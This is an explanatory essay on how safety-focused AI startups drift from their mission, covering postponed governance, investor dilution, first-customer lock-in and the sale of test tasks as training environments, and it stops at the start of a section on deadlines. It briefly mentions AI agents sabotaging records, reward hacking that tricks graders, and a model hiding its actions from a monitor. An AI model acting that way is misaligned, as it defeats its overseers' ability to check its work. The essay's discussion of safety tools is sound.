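# Mission drift in safety-focused AI startups

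## What mission drift is and how it is said to begin

Mission drift is a lasting gap between an organisation's founding purpose and what its staffing, spending and decisions actually serve. Management researchers have used the term mostly for social enterprises, which are businesses that try to solve a social problem by commercial means. A common example is microfinance, where some lenders that began by making very small loans to poor people moved toward larger loans and better-off clients. In AI, the worry concerns safety-focused startups, young companies whose founders gave reducing the risks of AI as a main reason for starting them. Some of these companies end up mainly making AI more capable. OpenAI and Anthropic are the largest companies whose founders gave this reason, but the worry extends to firms with only a handful of staff.

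### One founder's account

A comment on LessWrong, a web forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk, describes how this happens, based on the writer's personal experience of startups. The founders have no time at first, so they build a product prototype and skip two things that the writer regards as basic infrastructure: a value-aligned board (a board of directors whose majority sits there because of its commitment to the mission) and an incentive scheme that suits the mission. If the product succeeds, they have even less time, and their early choice has made the alternatives harder to adopt, an effect that social scientists call path dependence. The company's incentives are now different, and its culture changes with them. New people arrive and the work shifts toward capabilities. In the end, it is unclear whether this is a safety company or a capabilities company.

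This account is one person's testimony, and it includes no company names, no figures and no comparison with startups that did set up a board in their first month. Each step is still worth examining, because someone could check it against what companies have done and because none of the steps requires anyone to act in bad faith.

The same writer also suggests that drift can begin because startups attract people who want power, and power distorts their picture of the world. Founders who only lack time can deal with much of the problem by setting aside a few weeks for governance early on, but if their judgement is distorted, a board helps only when it can overrule them. The writer advises startups to get a good board and put their commitments in contracts, and doubts that venture capital suits safety startups at all.

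The founders of a startup own nearly all of it at first. This ownership is called equity. It comes as shares, or as options to buy shares later, and startups often use it to pay employees. Venture capital is money from funds that buy equity in many young companies, expecting most to disappoint and a few to grow enough to make up for the rest. Directors sit on the company's board, which sets strategic priorities, oversees risk and can replace senior executives (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023, *How to design an AI ethics board*). The charter, or certificate of incorporation, is the founding legal document that sets a company's purpose, share classes and voting rights.

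Governance is the set of rules that determine who can appoint, overrule and remove the leaders, and for what purpose. Weiss's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* treats control and cash flows as separate things that a startup divides among its entrepreneurs, investors and stakeholders. Founders can sell a claim on future profits without giving up control, and they can also lose control but remain rich. In OpenAI's "capped-profit" structure, a nonprofit parent had complete control while investors and employees could earn returns up to a cap.

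### Safety work and capabilities work

Capabilities work mainly makes AI systems able to do more, while safety work mainly makes them less dangerous. Training a larger model is clearly capabilities work, and building a monitor that catches an AI agent sabotaging its own records is clearly safety work. Much research has both effects.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual example of safety research with commercial side effects. People rate a model's answers, and training pushes the model toward the answers they prefer. Safety researchers wanted to make models do what people ask, but the technique also helped turn language models into products that people would pay for. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* calls such side effects "capabilities externalities". According to the list, people used to raise this worry about RLHF and now raise it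 about interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and evals (tests of what a model can or will do). The side effects also come through talent, funding and publicity. By the list's account, AI safety activity contributed in varying degrees to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

A test of how well a model can do AI research without help can warn a developer that a dangerous threshold is near, but it also gives all developers a score they can try to raise. In *What Makes an AI Startup "Net Positive" for Safety?*, a would-be founder asks whether such evals are harmful regardless of intent. The writer asks the same about training environments, in which a model learns by trial and error, and scaffolds, the software that lets a language model use tools and take actions. The writer also asks whether a startup would do net harm if it brought powerful AI slightly closer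 while making direct progress on the core problems of controlling superhuman systems. The writer doesn't expect full agreement, since people in the field sometimes hold opposite opinions about what is good for safety.

Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could caution a company against advancing capabilities faster than safety measures, a principle called differential technological development. By this standard, a startup could drift without renaming any of its projects, because what a project speeds up can depend on who buys the result. An auditor might use an interpretability tool to look for hidden deception in a model, while a developer might use the same tool to find out why its model is bad at programming and then fix the problem.

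Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models, while small safety firms sell testing, monitoring or interpretability tools, often to those same developers. Frontier developers need far more capital than a firm that sells tests. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism*, an opinion piece from the autumn of 2024, estimated that leading developers would need on the order of $100 billion, when OpenAI was raising about $7 billion at a valuation of $150 billion.

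*The case for AGI safety products* sets out the hopeful view that some tools meaningfully increase safety and also make a profit, so the two incentives are aligned well enough in at least some cases. It is a personal post by a member of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. The post appeared alongside the news that Apollo was becoming a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people affected. The writer therefore had an obvious interest in the claim being true, and limits it to systems able to automate safety research, finding the argument less clear for superintelligence. In the discussion of *there should be more alignment driven startups*, another supporter of safety startups concedes that such companies may optimise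 for whatever appeals to investors and lose sight of the most useful work.

So drift would look different at a frontier developer than at a firm that sells tools. A frontier developer does capabilities work from its first training run, so drift there would show in how much of its work goes to capabilities rather than safety, and in who wins internal arguments. At a firm that sells tools, how customers use the tools is better evidence of drift than the tools themselves.

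### What counts as drift

The definition at the head of this section is about what a company does. In *Anchors Aweigh* (2019), the management scholars Grimes, Williams and Zhao instead define mission drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. A later reply, *Beyond hybridity*, keeps perception in the definition. In their theory, every organisation faces conflicting and changing values from investors, customers, regulators and its own staff, and the conflict leads it to act in ways that break with its past pattern. Outsiders then judge whether it is still authentic and whether it is responsive to the world around it. A company can look both inauthentic and responsive, which is why the three scholars think drift sometimes helps. Their example of the opposite failure is Blockbuster, the video rental chain, which recommitted to its existing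 business while Netflix built a new one. In an article for investors, Grimes (2019) wrote that it is lazy, and often false, to assume that new directions must damage a company.

That seems right for a video rental chain. A safety-focused startup is a harder case, because a change that helps it survive may do nothing to reduce the risks of AI, or may increase them.

Another problem with the perceptual definition is that a company that gave up its safety purpose in an orderly way, with good press releases, would have drifted less than one that did so clumsily. Grimes and colleagues argue that outsiders forgive a departure more readily when leaders coordinate it, because it then looks intentional and public announcements can present it as building on the past. Their example is Google, which moved into robotics, health and biotechnology, well outside its stated mission of organising the world's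 information. Audiences saw this as sensible growth, and Larry Page, Google's co-founder, later suggested that the company had outgrown its mission statement. For AI safety, a company's decisions and its use of people and money are a better test of drift than outsiders' perceptions, although those perceptions affect whether employees and customers object.

The theory is more useful for explaining how drift happens. The founder's chain describes uncoordinated change, in which no one decides to leave the mission. Grimes and colleagues cite a study of a church that changed radically as small decisions amplified one another, and another of liberal arts colleges whose new techniques for managing enrolment brought in market values that conflicted with their teaching. They also propose that organisations change the core of their business most readily when they have very few resources, because they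 depend on whoever supplies them, or very many, because they become less disciplined. They infer this from earlier studies and do not test it. If they are right, a two-person startup and a developer with billions in the bank are both at risk of drift.

Schuett and colleagues apply the term to AI companies but describe a narrower mechanism, in which new investors who care more about profit could gradually shift a company away from safety. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales use the related term "amoral drift" for the way market pressure makes companies give up social commitments.

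Founders can change their plans for good reasons without abandoning their mission, even if the change looks like drift from the outside. Suppose a team sets out to do safety research on small models, finds that the behaviour it worries about appears only in large ones, and starts training large ones. A founder under commercial pressure would give the same reason for training large models. To tell the two cases apart, it helps to know whether the founders gave their reasons before any money depended on the decision, and whether they have said what evidence would make them reverse it.

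A pivot is a change of product after an idea fails. Andon Labs, an AI safety startup, had to drop its first idea while at the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Three weeks later the team was working on something new that brought in revenue. The company says it had found a customer to build for, largely through introductions from the AI safety community, but had not settled on a concrete idea. This pivot was not mission drift, because the company's mission was separate from its product. But a firm that builds what one customer wants gives that customer considerable influence over its direction, so whether it keeps to its mission depends partly on who the customer is.

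A founder also cannot drift from a mission he or she never held. In that case the stated mission differed from the founder's real aims from the first day, though outsiders might well call it drift once they noticed. The popularity of AI safety gives people a reason to claim the mission anyway. A board that such a founder picks will not help much. The LessWrong writer suggests leaving co-founders who are cagey about binding commitments, which addresses this problem more than drift.

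Drift is hardest to identify when a company grows. A startup might grow from ten people, eight of them working on safety, to a hundred, with twenty on safety. Its safety staff would have more than doubled, while their share of the company would have fallen from 80% to 20%. Those figures alone don't show whether the company has drifted. It may be doing more for its purpose than before if the other eighty employees earn the money that pays for the safety staff, and the safety staff can still stop a dangerous release. But it has drifted if the safety staff lose every argument.

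### Signs to look for

The share of staff and computing power that goes to safety is still a good place to start looking for mission drift. Safety researchers need computing power to run experiments on large models, and product teams want the same machines. OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. According to an Interconnects essay, OpenAI could no longer keep to such a figure because of growing investment and competition. Jan Leike, who led the team, resigned after disagreements with the leadership. The essay is commentary and does not document where the computing power went. Even so, it is easier to hold a company to a number it has stated in advance than to a value, although managers can inflate a percentage by counting work that mostly improves the product as "safety".

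The second thing to check is who can delay a release. Schuett and colleagues note that an ethics board might be able to veto or at least delay one, depending on its powers, but usually cannot force the board of directors to do anything. Past conflicts are better evidence of who holds power than organisation charts. Axon, which makes Tasers, had an ethics board for AI and policing. Nine of its eleven members resigned after the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting them.

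Promotions are harder for outsiders to see than for employees, because companies rarely publish who was promoted and why. If a company promotes people who ship features over those who find reasons to wait, new hires will work out what it wants, whatever they were told in onboarding.

Changes in stated purpose are public, at least when they reach the charter. Transform Finance's *Governance is a Design Problem* recounts the case of Allbirds, a shoe company that went public in 2021 as a public benefit corporation with environmental conservation in its charter. After years of falling sales, it sold the shoe business for $39 million, took the name NewBird AI and asked stockholders to remove the environmental commitments so that it could move into energy-intensive computing. Few cases are that clear, and new wording can also be an attempt at repair. Facebook rewrote its mission statement after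 heavy public criticism, and Grimes and colleagues read this as part of an effort to bring its actions back into line with its identity. Unchanged wording is also weak evidence that a company has kept to its mission. Grimes observes that big banks caught up in the financial crisis had published mission statements about integrity and trust.

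## How founders come to postpone governance

The first reason founders give for postponing governance is a lack of time. A startup can put it off for its whole first year without losing anything that year, because defaults apply wherever the founders haven't made a choice.

### What founders can leave undecided

A US startup that hopes to raise venture capital usually incorporates as an ordinary for-profit corporation, most often in Delaware. The founders could instead set up a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation, but law firms' templates and online incorporation services tend to produce the ordinary kind unless someone asks for something else. The template also supplies a statement of purpose, which usually lets the company carry on any lawful business, whether that is auditing AI models for deception or training the largest model it can afford.

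The founders then name themselves as the only directors. In a company of two people this makes little difference day to day, since they would make the same decisions anyway. But it means there is no other director to object if both founders change their minds about the mission.

Vesting is also easy to skip. Under a vesting agreement, founders earn their shares over time, often four years, and lose the unearned shares if they leave. Without one, a founder who owns half the company and quits after six months to join a large AI developer keeps all of those shares and half the votes, including on any later change to the charter.

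Founders with equal shares need a rule for deadlock, such as a named outsider who casts the deciding vote. About 42% of two-founder teams split their equity evenly, according to the startup lawyer Mike Pestana in *How to Split Co-Founder Equity (The Right Way)*. Neither founder then has voting control, and Pestana warns that a company can die in "voting limbo". But a deadlock rule seems unnecessary, even slightly insulting, while the founders still agree about everything.

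Who may approve a release is probably the easiest decision to forget, though it matters most for safety, because a startup has nothing to release in its first months. A safety startup might later have to decide whether to publish a test of dangerous capabilities, or whether to sell a monitoring tool to a developer that would use it to train models faster. If the founders have written no rule, the decision is made by the chief executive or by whoever has the access needed to make the release.

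### Why waiting looks reasonable

A startup's runway is the number of months before its money runs out. A team with $300,000 in the bank that spends $30,000 a month has ten months. The founders would find it hard to justify spending one of those months setting up a board instead of looking for a customer, because the company will close if it runs out of money but can probably get through the year without a rule for resolving deadlocks.

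Accelerators, which are short programmes that prepare startups to raise money, add a deadline. For *Fast times at InnoTech* (2015), Elana Feldman observed two sessions of a twelve-week accelerator and conducted 57 interviews with founders, alumni and managers. Feldman found that acceleration there meant getting funding sooner, having expected the programme to concentrate on refining business ideas. The managers wanted founders to sign up customers and develop a good story for investors. They advised one team against working on its marketing materials, because investors wouldn't care about them. At orientation, one of the accelerator's partners told founders that raising money gets very hard if they haven't done it within three months of the programme's end.

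Feldman did not study governance, but a deadlock rule would probably rank low in such a programme, because it attracts no customers and would add little to a presentation. The pressure affected founders differently. Some felt that the programme's schedule suited their company's stage, while others felt out of step with it.

Standard documents let founders take their first outside money without discussing control. Many US startups use a SAFE (simple agreement for future equity), a short contract under which an investor pays now and receives shares in a later round. Until then the investor usually has no vote, so the founders keep control of the company and nothing seems to have changed.

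Founders have to divide the shares between themselves, and many spend very little time even on that. Thomas Hellmann and Noam Wasserman studied 1,367 high-technology startup teams and found that 42% agreed on the split within one day, which they call the "quick handshake", and 32% split the shares equally, according to Startup Genome's *The Global Startup Ecosystem Report 2021*.

Hellmann and Wasserman, in *The First Deal*, found that equal equity splits among founders went with lower company valuations in the first financing round, and that the link was stronger in teams that had decided quickly. However, they attribute the effect to unobserved differences between teams, so the finding does not show that haste itself lowers valuations. The journal version reports that teams with equal splits are less likely to raise money from outside investors, and again attributes this to the kind of team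 that chooses an equal split. Founders who skip governance may likewise differ from founders who don't, in which case persuading them to adopt it might change less than one would hope.

Some evidence suggests that haste also affects the quality of decisions. *Organizations that move fast really do break things*, from the House of Innovation at the Stockholm School of Economics, summarises research finding that organisations whose culture favours quick progress over assessment were more likely to make unethical decisions. In Stanford eCorner's *Speed Versus Long-Term Success [Explicit]* (2024), Stanford professor Huggy Rao describes research linking an emphasis on speed to errors and lies. These findings concern organisations in general. They make it plausible that a rushed founder will choose badly, but they don't show how often rushed founders of safety startups do.

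Founders of safety startups have another reason to hurry. A founder who expects AI to become dangerous within three years will see a month of legal work as almost 3% of the time left. Some people who build AI safety organisations want the field to grow ten- to a hundredfold within eight years, and complain that funders treat rapid growth as a risk.

Short AI timelines make postponing governance more dangerous. If the hard decisions are three years away, the company may face them with whatever board it has by default. A founder who expects this timeline but plans to sort out governance in year four is in effect choosing to face those decisions without it.

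All of these reasons rest on the belief that founders can add structure later. Legally they can, because a company can amend its charter at any time if the right people agree, but the list of those people gets longer with each round of investment.

### Who has to agree later

In a hypothetical company, two founders start with half the shares each, and their early backers, the seed investors, then get 20%. The company next holds a priced round, a sale of new shares at an agreed price, usually with special rights attached. Startups call these rounds Series A, Series B and so on.

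In Series A, new investors buy 25% of the company, and the company sets aside another 10% as an option pool for employees. The existing owners keep the remaining 65%, so the founders' stake falls from 80% to 52% (80 × 0.65). Series B investors then buy 20%, which reduces the founders' stake to 41.6% (52 × 0.8).

| Owner | At founding | After seed | After Series A | After Series B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
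| Two founders together | 100% | 80% | 52% | 41.6% |
| Seed investors | – | 20% | 13% | 10.4% |
| Series A investors | – | – | 25% | 20% |
| Option pool | – | – | 10% | 8% |
| Series B investors | – | – | – | 20% |

Amending a Delaware company's charter normally requires approval by the board and then by a majority of the voting shares. In this example, the seed investors hold ordinary shares, while the Series A and Series B investors hold preferred shares, which carry privileges that the founders' shares lack. Venture investors usually get preferred shares and board seats, and often the power to veto major corporate actions, as Fan and Nguyen (2025) explain in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*. Suppose this company also needs consent from a majority of the preferred shares to amend its charter or change the number of directors.

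When founders start a company, they can write any purpose they like into its charter. They can also appoint a mission director, a board member who protects that purpose. They need only each other's agreement to do either.

After the seed investment, the founders can still do both things without asking anyone, because they hold 80% of the votes and all the board seats. But it now matters more that they stay united. One founder and the seed investors together hold 60%, which under ordinary rules is enough to vote the other founder off the board. If only one founder cares about the mission, that founder can already lose control of it. (If the seed investors have used SAFEs and are still waiting for their shares, they have no votes yet, and the founders are back in the position they had at founding.)

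The founders lose the freedom to change the company's purpose a full round before they lose their majority. After Series A, their 52% of the company gives them about 58% of the votes if no employee has exercised options, which carry no votes until they become shares. The founders would then win any ordinary shareholder vote. They would also have two of the three board seats if the Series A investors took one. But they can't add a purpose clause unless those investors agree, because the investors can veto charter amendments. They would also need the investors' consent to create a board seat for a mission director, unless one of the founders gave up a seat.

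After Series B, the founders have about 45% of the votes. Even if employees had exercised every option and voted with them, they would reach only 49.6%, so they need some investors' support to win even an ordinary vote. Adding a purpose clause or a board seat also requires a majority of the preferred shares. Series A and Series B investors each hold exactly half of those shares, so either group can block the change. If the board has two founders, two investors and one independent director, the founders also need another director's vote to put an amendment to the shareholders.

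Some investor vetoes cover only amendments that harm the preferred shares, and founders could then argue that a purpose clause does no harm. Investors might reply that a clause letting directors put safety ahead of profit does harm those shares. Founders can also give themselves shares with extra votes from the start, though this protects the mission only as long as the founders believe in it.

Dilution can go much further than in the example. Fan and Nguyen cite a lawsuit over the startup NetScaler, where the venture firm Sequoia had secured 60% ownership and a founder ended up with 3%. They also note that when a company misses its targets, new investors may insist on a new board that they control as a condition of rescuing it.

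Investors may well agree to a safety purpose when founders ask for one. Before a round closes, they consider the purpose clause along with the other terms, and a fund that dislikes it can decline to invest. After the round, founders are asking investors to give up something they have already paid for, and the investors can ask for something in return.

### What research on founding conditions has found

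The difficulty goes beyond legal consent. The sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe argued in 1965 that organisations keep features of the period in which they began long after it has passed. Researchers now call this imprinting. In *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) apply the idea to founders, who they think impose a cultural template on a new company. They also draw on an earlier theory by Michael Hannan and John Freeman, in which an organisation's mission is the hardest feature to change, followed in order by its form of authority, core technology and marketing.

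Their evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began studying Silicon Valley technology firms in the mid-1990s. The firms had at least ten employees and were no more than about ten years old. Researchers asked a founder of each firm what organisational model he or she had in mind at the start, and asked the current chief executive the same about the present. They coded the answers for what tied employees to the firm, how it selected them and how it coordinated their work.

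Five combinations were common enough to be given names. The most popular was the "engineering" model, in which the firm hires people for specific skills, keeps them with challenging work and relies on colleagues to supervise each other. "Commitment" firms hire for cultural fit and try to build something like a family. "Star" firms recruit elite talent and give them autonomy. "Bureaucracy" firms depend on formal procedures, and in "autocracy" firms the boss pays people and watches them closely.

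*The Road Taken* (Baron, Burton and Hannan, 1996) used 100 of these firms to examine how founders' models shaped the later management of staff. In a further comparison, a founder's original model was strongly related to how much administration the firm had years later, but the current chief executive's model was not. This was the project's most direct sign of imprinting. It also gives some reason to trust the founders' memories, because if people had adjusted their stories to fit the present, the chief executives' answers should have matched the firm's current administration better.

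Hannan and colleagues found that, at any given moment, a firm that had changed its founder's model was about three times as likely to fail as an otherwise similar firm that hadn't. Hiring an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference to that risk by itself. They had complete information on 154 firms, 28 of which had failed by the middle of 2001. Between 40% and 49% of the firms in the project, depending on how one counts, had moved away from the founder's model by the time the researchers visited.

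Among the 42 firms that went public after joining the study, market value grew about 5% a month more slowly at those that had changed their model. By the paper's calculation, a firm that kept its model would be worth 5.8 times as much after three years as one that didn't, but 42 companies during the dot-com boom and crash are weak evidence for such a large difference. Changing the model had no significant effect on whether a firm went public.

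*Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001), which had usable turnover data from 101 firms, also found that more employees left when a firm changed its organizational model. The paper's simplest statistical model implies annual turnover of about 7% at firms where nothing had changed and about 21% at firms that had changed on all three dimensions. (The paper gives the gap as only 3.9 percentage points because it squares the difference between two square roots instead of subtracting their squares.) The extra departures seemed to come mostly from the longest-serving employees. The researchers couldn't date the changes, so high turnover might have led some firms to change their organizational model, rather than the other way round. They call their findings "suggestive, not definitive".

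This research suggests that employees join on certain terms, spoken or not, and that changing those terms later is disruptive even when no lawyer or investor objects. If a company hired its first fifteen people to ship quickly, they may feel that a new release rule changes the job they accepted. But none of the research measured boards, charters or social missions, so it would be a stretch to tell a founder that adding a mission director in year three will triple the company's risk of failure.

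Imprinting also raises a problem for the founder's account of drift. If early choices last, a sincere safety mission should last too, especially since the mission is supposed to be the hardest thing to change. One possible explanation is that companies keep what they practised in the first year, which may not be what the founders intended. Founders who talk about safety but hire, pay and make decisions like any other startup would then pass on those habits. This is plausible, but the Stanford data can't confirm it, because the researchers coded what founders said they had in mind rather than what they did.

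### Whether early governance is worth the time

Most startups fail, and a failed company does not need a mission director. Most also never face the vetoes in the example above, since fewer than 1% of US startups receive venture capital, according to a figure that Fan and Nguyen cite. The share is presumably higher among startups that seek it. Delay can also make a company fail. Gavilan Computer raised $31 million from venture capitalists, but it lost its technical lead through delays and indecision and filed for bankruptcy protection in October 1984. On this view, founders should first build something people want and deal with control once the company is viable.

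The chance that a startup will fail before its governance matters is a good reason to postpone time-consuming governance work. Suppose one startup in ten survives long enough for its governance to matter, and recruiting an independent board takes 300 hours. Founders as a group would then spend 3,000 hours, about a year and a half of one person's work, for each company that benefits. But if the quickest steps take 20 hours, the total falls to 200 hours, or about five working weeks, per surviving company. Many founders would gladly spend that time to avoid having to win over two sets of investors later.

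Several of the governance decisions that founders skip would take little time or money. A purpose clause is a paragraph in a document that the founders have to file anyway. Standard vesting agreements exist, and most investors will ask for one. A deadlock rule and a rule about who may approve releases can each fit on a page. Two founders who agree could probably draft all of this in an afternoon and pay a lawyer for a few hours to check it. If they disagree, it is better to find out before they have employees.

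A more serious objection is that founders know least about their company at the start. They may not yet know which risks their product will create, and a badly chosen director or a narrow purpose clause could hold them to a plan that turns out to be wrong. The Stanford research gives this objection some support: if changing a founding model is disruptive, founders have a reason not to settle on one too soon. They also have a reason to keep the first version of their governance terms short and broad. A purpose clause about reducing catastrophic risks from AI would still apply after most changes of product, while one about interpretability tools might be out of date within the first year.

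The Stanford data show little sign that early structure does harm, although the numbers are small. Firms whose founders had a bureaucratic model in mind did not fail significantly more often than engineering firms. Baron and colleagues speculate that such founders had planned for growth. They describe one who installed systems suited to a far larger company, some of them not yet fully used, and who planned to hire a full-time personnel specialist at 50 employees. The company's turnover was low. None of the 11 firms that began with the commitment model failed, and such firms went public at about three times the rate of engineering firms. Their founders had evidently thought about what kind of organisation they wanted, and doing so does not seem to have slowed them down.

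The expensive steps, such as finding an independent director or creating a special class of shares, can wait until the company looks likely to survive. A sensible deadline is the first priced round, when the founders have some evidence that it will survive and are already paying lawyers to rewrite the charter. After the investors have signed, the founders may need their permission to make these changes.

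## How a first product and its deadlines limit later choices

Founders are usually building a prototype while they put off governance. If someone wants to buy it, the company's work can begin to change before any investor asks for a board seat.

### From demo to business

Suppose two founders want to catch deception by AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks without supervision. They build a demo that reads an agent's actions and flags suspicious ones. A bank sees the demo and asks whether it could also stop the bank's customer-service agent from revealing account details. The bank will pay, and the founders have six months of money left, so they agree.

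The bank then requires the monitor to respond within a fifth of a second, run on the bank's own servers and produce logs that compliance staff can read. None of this has much to do with deception, but the founders have to write code for all of it, and they hire engineers who have worked with banks. A year later, a second bank asks for the same product.

Invented figures show how the early choice makes alternatives more costly. Each engineer costs $200,000 a year. Serving the first bank takes four engineers and brings in $600,000, a loss of $200,000. Having two engineers research deception that year, with no buyer, would lose $400,000, so the bank work leaves the company $200,000 better off. The second bank also pays $600,000 but needs only one engineer because the code already exists, so it yields a profit of $400,000. Deception research would still lose $400,000, so the gap between the two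 options grows from $200,000 to $800,000, even though the founders consider deception just as important as before.

This company's work on deception can lapse even though nobody has decided to stop it, because no customer asks about it and the engineer doing it is the easiest one to reassign when the bank's system fails.

One commenter on *The case for AGI safety products* argues that founders should keep changing direction until they find something people want, then use the money and the larger team to build a second product for safety. That could work, but each year the founders would have to give up more income to do it. After two rounds of investment, they might also need their investors' support.

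### Which safety products sell

In BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* (2026), Lysander Mawby and Josh Landes list products that a safety startup could sell now. Mawby is building a safety company, and Landes works at BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses. They suggest interpretability and testing tools for frontier model developers, and misuse monitoring and red-teaming (hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses) for firms that build applications on those models. Large organisations that use AI could buy guardrails and tools that detect false answers. The list also includes audits, certification and insurance.

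*The case for AGI safety products* names companies already in these markets, including Goodfire in interpretability, and Irregular and Gray Swan in security. Apollo Research itself now builds tools for observing and controlling AI coding agents. The post describes agent monitoring as the most obvious match between profit and safety, but adds that nobody has yet verified this in practice.

Security and reliability are the easiest to sell because companies already budget for them. An older proposal, *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, also recommends data protection, access control and reliability for companies that deploy AI. These products prevent the buyer's own losses, whereas catastrophic risks fall mostly on other people, so a buyer has little financial reason to pay for reducing them.

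For example, a company might face a 5% chance each year of a data leak that would cost it $2 million. A monitor that halves this chance is worth $50,000 a year to the company. Suppose the monitor also lowers the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe by one in a million. That is worth $1 million a year to the world, but if the company would bear 0.01% of the damage, it gains only $100 a year. If the startup selling the monitor dropped the feature that guards against catastrophe, the company should be willing to pay almost the same price.

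### When developers train on safety tests

Some safety products can also be used directly in a developer's training runs. For example, a firm might build tasks to test whether an AI agent can break into a computer network. Each task has a simulated network, an instruction and a program, called a grader, that checks whether the agent got in. A developer runs the tasks before releasing a model and treats a high score as a warning.

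The same parts can serve as a training environment that teaches a model to break into networks. The model attempts the task many times, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes it more likely to repeat whatever the grader scored well. BlueDot Impact's *Give AI companies something to aim* explains that a test's scoring rubric can serve as the reward in training, so anyone who has designed a good test has done most of the work of building an environment.

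The BlueDot post tells people who care about safety that AI companies will pay for environments, perhaps starting with a set of about 100 problems. It also warns them against general capabilities "dressed up in safety language". In its example, making a model better at Python programming would be a general improvement, but making it better with a software library for interpretability research would remove an obstacle to safety work.

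Demand for training material seems to be much larger than demand for tests. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at environment startups and AI developers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. An employee of one startup estimated that requests for training environments outnumbered requests for benchmarking by 10 or 20 to one. Several interviewees put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and contracts often came to six or seven figures per quarter.

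If every order were for 100 tasks at $1,000 each, one testing order would bring in $100,000 and 10 to 20 training orders $1 million to $2 million. Training would then supply 91% to 95% of the firm's revenue. The ratio of training to testing orders is one employee's estimate, and a startup known for its environments will attract customers who want them. Barber and Denain give no separate price for test tasks, so it is unclear whether developers pay more for the same task when they plan to train on it. But the number of orders alone could give the firm a strong incentive to favor training.

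Customers who buy tasks for training also want different tasks from those safety testers want. A safety tester learns something from a task that every current model fails, because the failure suggests that models don't yet have the dangerous ability. A developer can't train on that task, because the model has no successful attempts to learn from. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted models to pass at least 2% or 3% of the time. A firm that fills such orders will spend much of its time making tasks learnable.

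Selling a task for training also makes it less useful as a test. Once a developer has trained a model on it, a good score may show only that the model has learned that task. According to two founders, exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as ordinary ones. A firm that accepts an exclusive deal may be unable to use the tasks to test models from its customer's competitors.

Buyers and safety researchers are both concerned about reward hacking, in which a model tricks the grader without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees considered resistance to it the most important mark of quality. A better grader could make a model less inclined to cheat, but it also makes capabilities training more effective. Environment companies often can't see how developers use what they buy, so the companies may not know which effect matters more.

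There seems to be no well-documented case of a firm that set out to test for dangerous abilities and then moved mainly into selling training material. Sandbox AI, an early-stage startup, advertises environments that provoke deception and similar failures, and offers to license the resulting data to frontier developers. But it presents the product as both a safety test and a training environment, so this isn't evidence of such a shift. Synaptic's list for investors, *RL environments startups and founders*, includes Andon Labs but describes its work as safety benchmarks and evaluations, and doesn't show how customers use them. This market operates largely in private, so outsiders could easily miss a firm that had made the shift.

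Monitoring tools raise a milder form of the same problem. In the discussion of *The case for AGI safety products*, a reader considering building safety monitors worried that the monitors would mainly make AI reliable enough for commercial use. The reader suggested asking whether the capabilities team at a company that cared about safety only as far as it needed to make money might build the same thing. The post's author replied that monitors might well make AI applications more effective but were unlikely to advance the most capable models, which hundreds of people already work on full-time. The reader answered that more useful applications make it more profitable to develop those models. Neither estimated the size of this effect, which is probably small for any one startup.

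### Whether revenue can correct a mission

Mawby and Landes accept that many startups with a strong safety thesis will drift into capabilities work or faster-growing markets. But they argue that drift is "often a feature rather than a bug" when the original mission was ill-conceived. They say a grant-funded group can work on the wrong problem for years, as long as it persuades funders and fellow researchers that the problem matters, whereas a company finds out sooner because customers don't buy its product. They add that others can learn from a company's bankruptcy because it is public, while the failure of research that nobody adopts goes unnoticed.

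Customers teach founders things that grantmakers can't. If a monitor wrongly flags 2% of an agent's actions, and the agent takes 10,000 actions a day, a customer who has to read the 200 daily false alarms will complain within a week. A research group that tests its monitor only on stored data might publish the 2% figure and never learn that the tool is unusable.

Revenue measures what buyers want, which matches the reduction of risk only when buyers bear enough of the harm to care about it and can tell whether the product prevents it. What the company learns from ordinary failures must also carry over to dangerous ones. *The case for AGI safety products* makes a similar condition central to its argument: improving the product for customers must also make frontier AI safer, or the company will be "pulled sideways" toward short-term profit.

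A startup could have many satisfied customers and still add little to safety overall if its work replaces effort that AI companies would have made anyway. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* sets out a model in which some safety work has this effect.

A monitor for coding agents meets these conditions for common accidents. If an agent deletes a customer's database, the customer pays for the damage, knows that the monitor missed it and can demand a fix. The conditions are much harder to meet for a model that deliberately hides what it is doing. The customer may never learn that the monitor missed something, and will probably renew the contract. In that case the startup is also failing without knowing it, and its revenue makes the failure harder to notice.

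Low sales can be equally hard to interpret. If nobody buys a test for deception, the test may be bad, deception may be rarer than the founders feared, or the danger may be real but fall on people who are not the customers. Only the first two explanations give the founders a reason to revise their mission, while the third is a reason to look for grants. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, invited proposals for tests of AI capabilities because, it argued, such tests were not on track to play the role expected of them in safety policies.

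Mawby and Landes also point to companies that used their market position to spread safety measures, such as Volvo, which gave away its patent for the three-point seatbelt. They acknowledge that most of their examples are large, established companies, so the examples don't show that a startup could afford to do the same. They also don't name any grant-funded AI safety group that drifted unnoticed. Their point about grants is plausible, but it is based on the incentives of researchers and funders, just as the worry about startups is based largely on those of founders.

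A change of direction is more likely to be a correction rather than mission drift if the founders have learned something about the risk itself, and not only about which customers pay promptly.

### How deadlines lower standards

A company with customers also has release dates, and repeated deadlines can lower its safety standards without anyone deciding to lower them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in her study of the 1986 space shuttle Challenger disaster, which killed all seven astronauts on board. People depart from a safety standard, nothing bad happens, and they gradually come to see the departure as normal.

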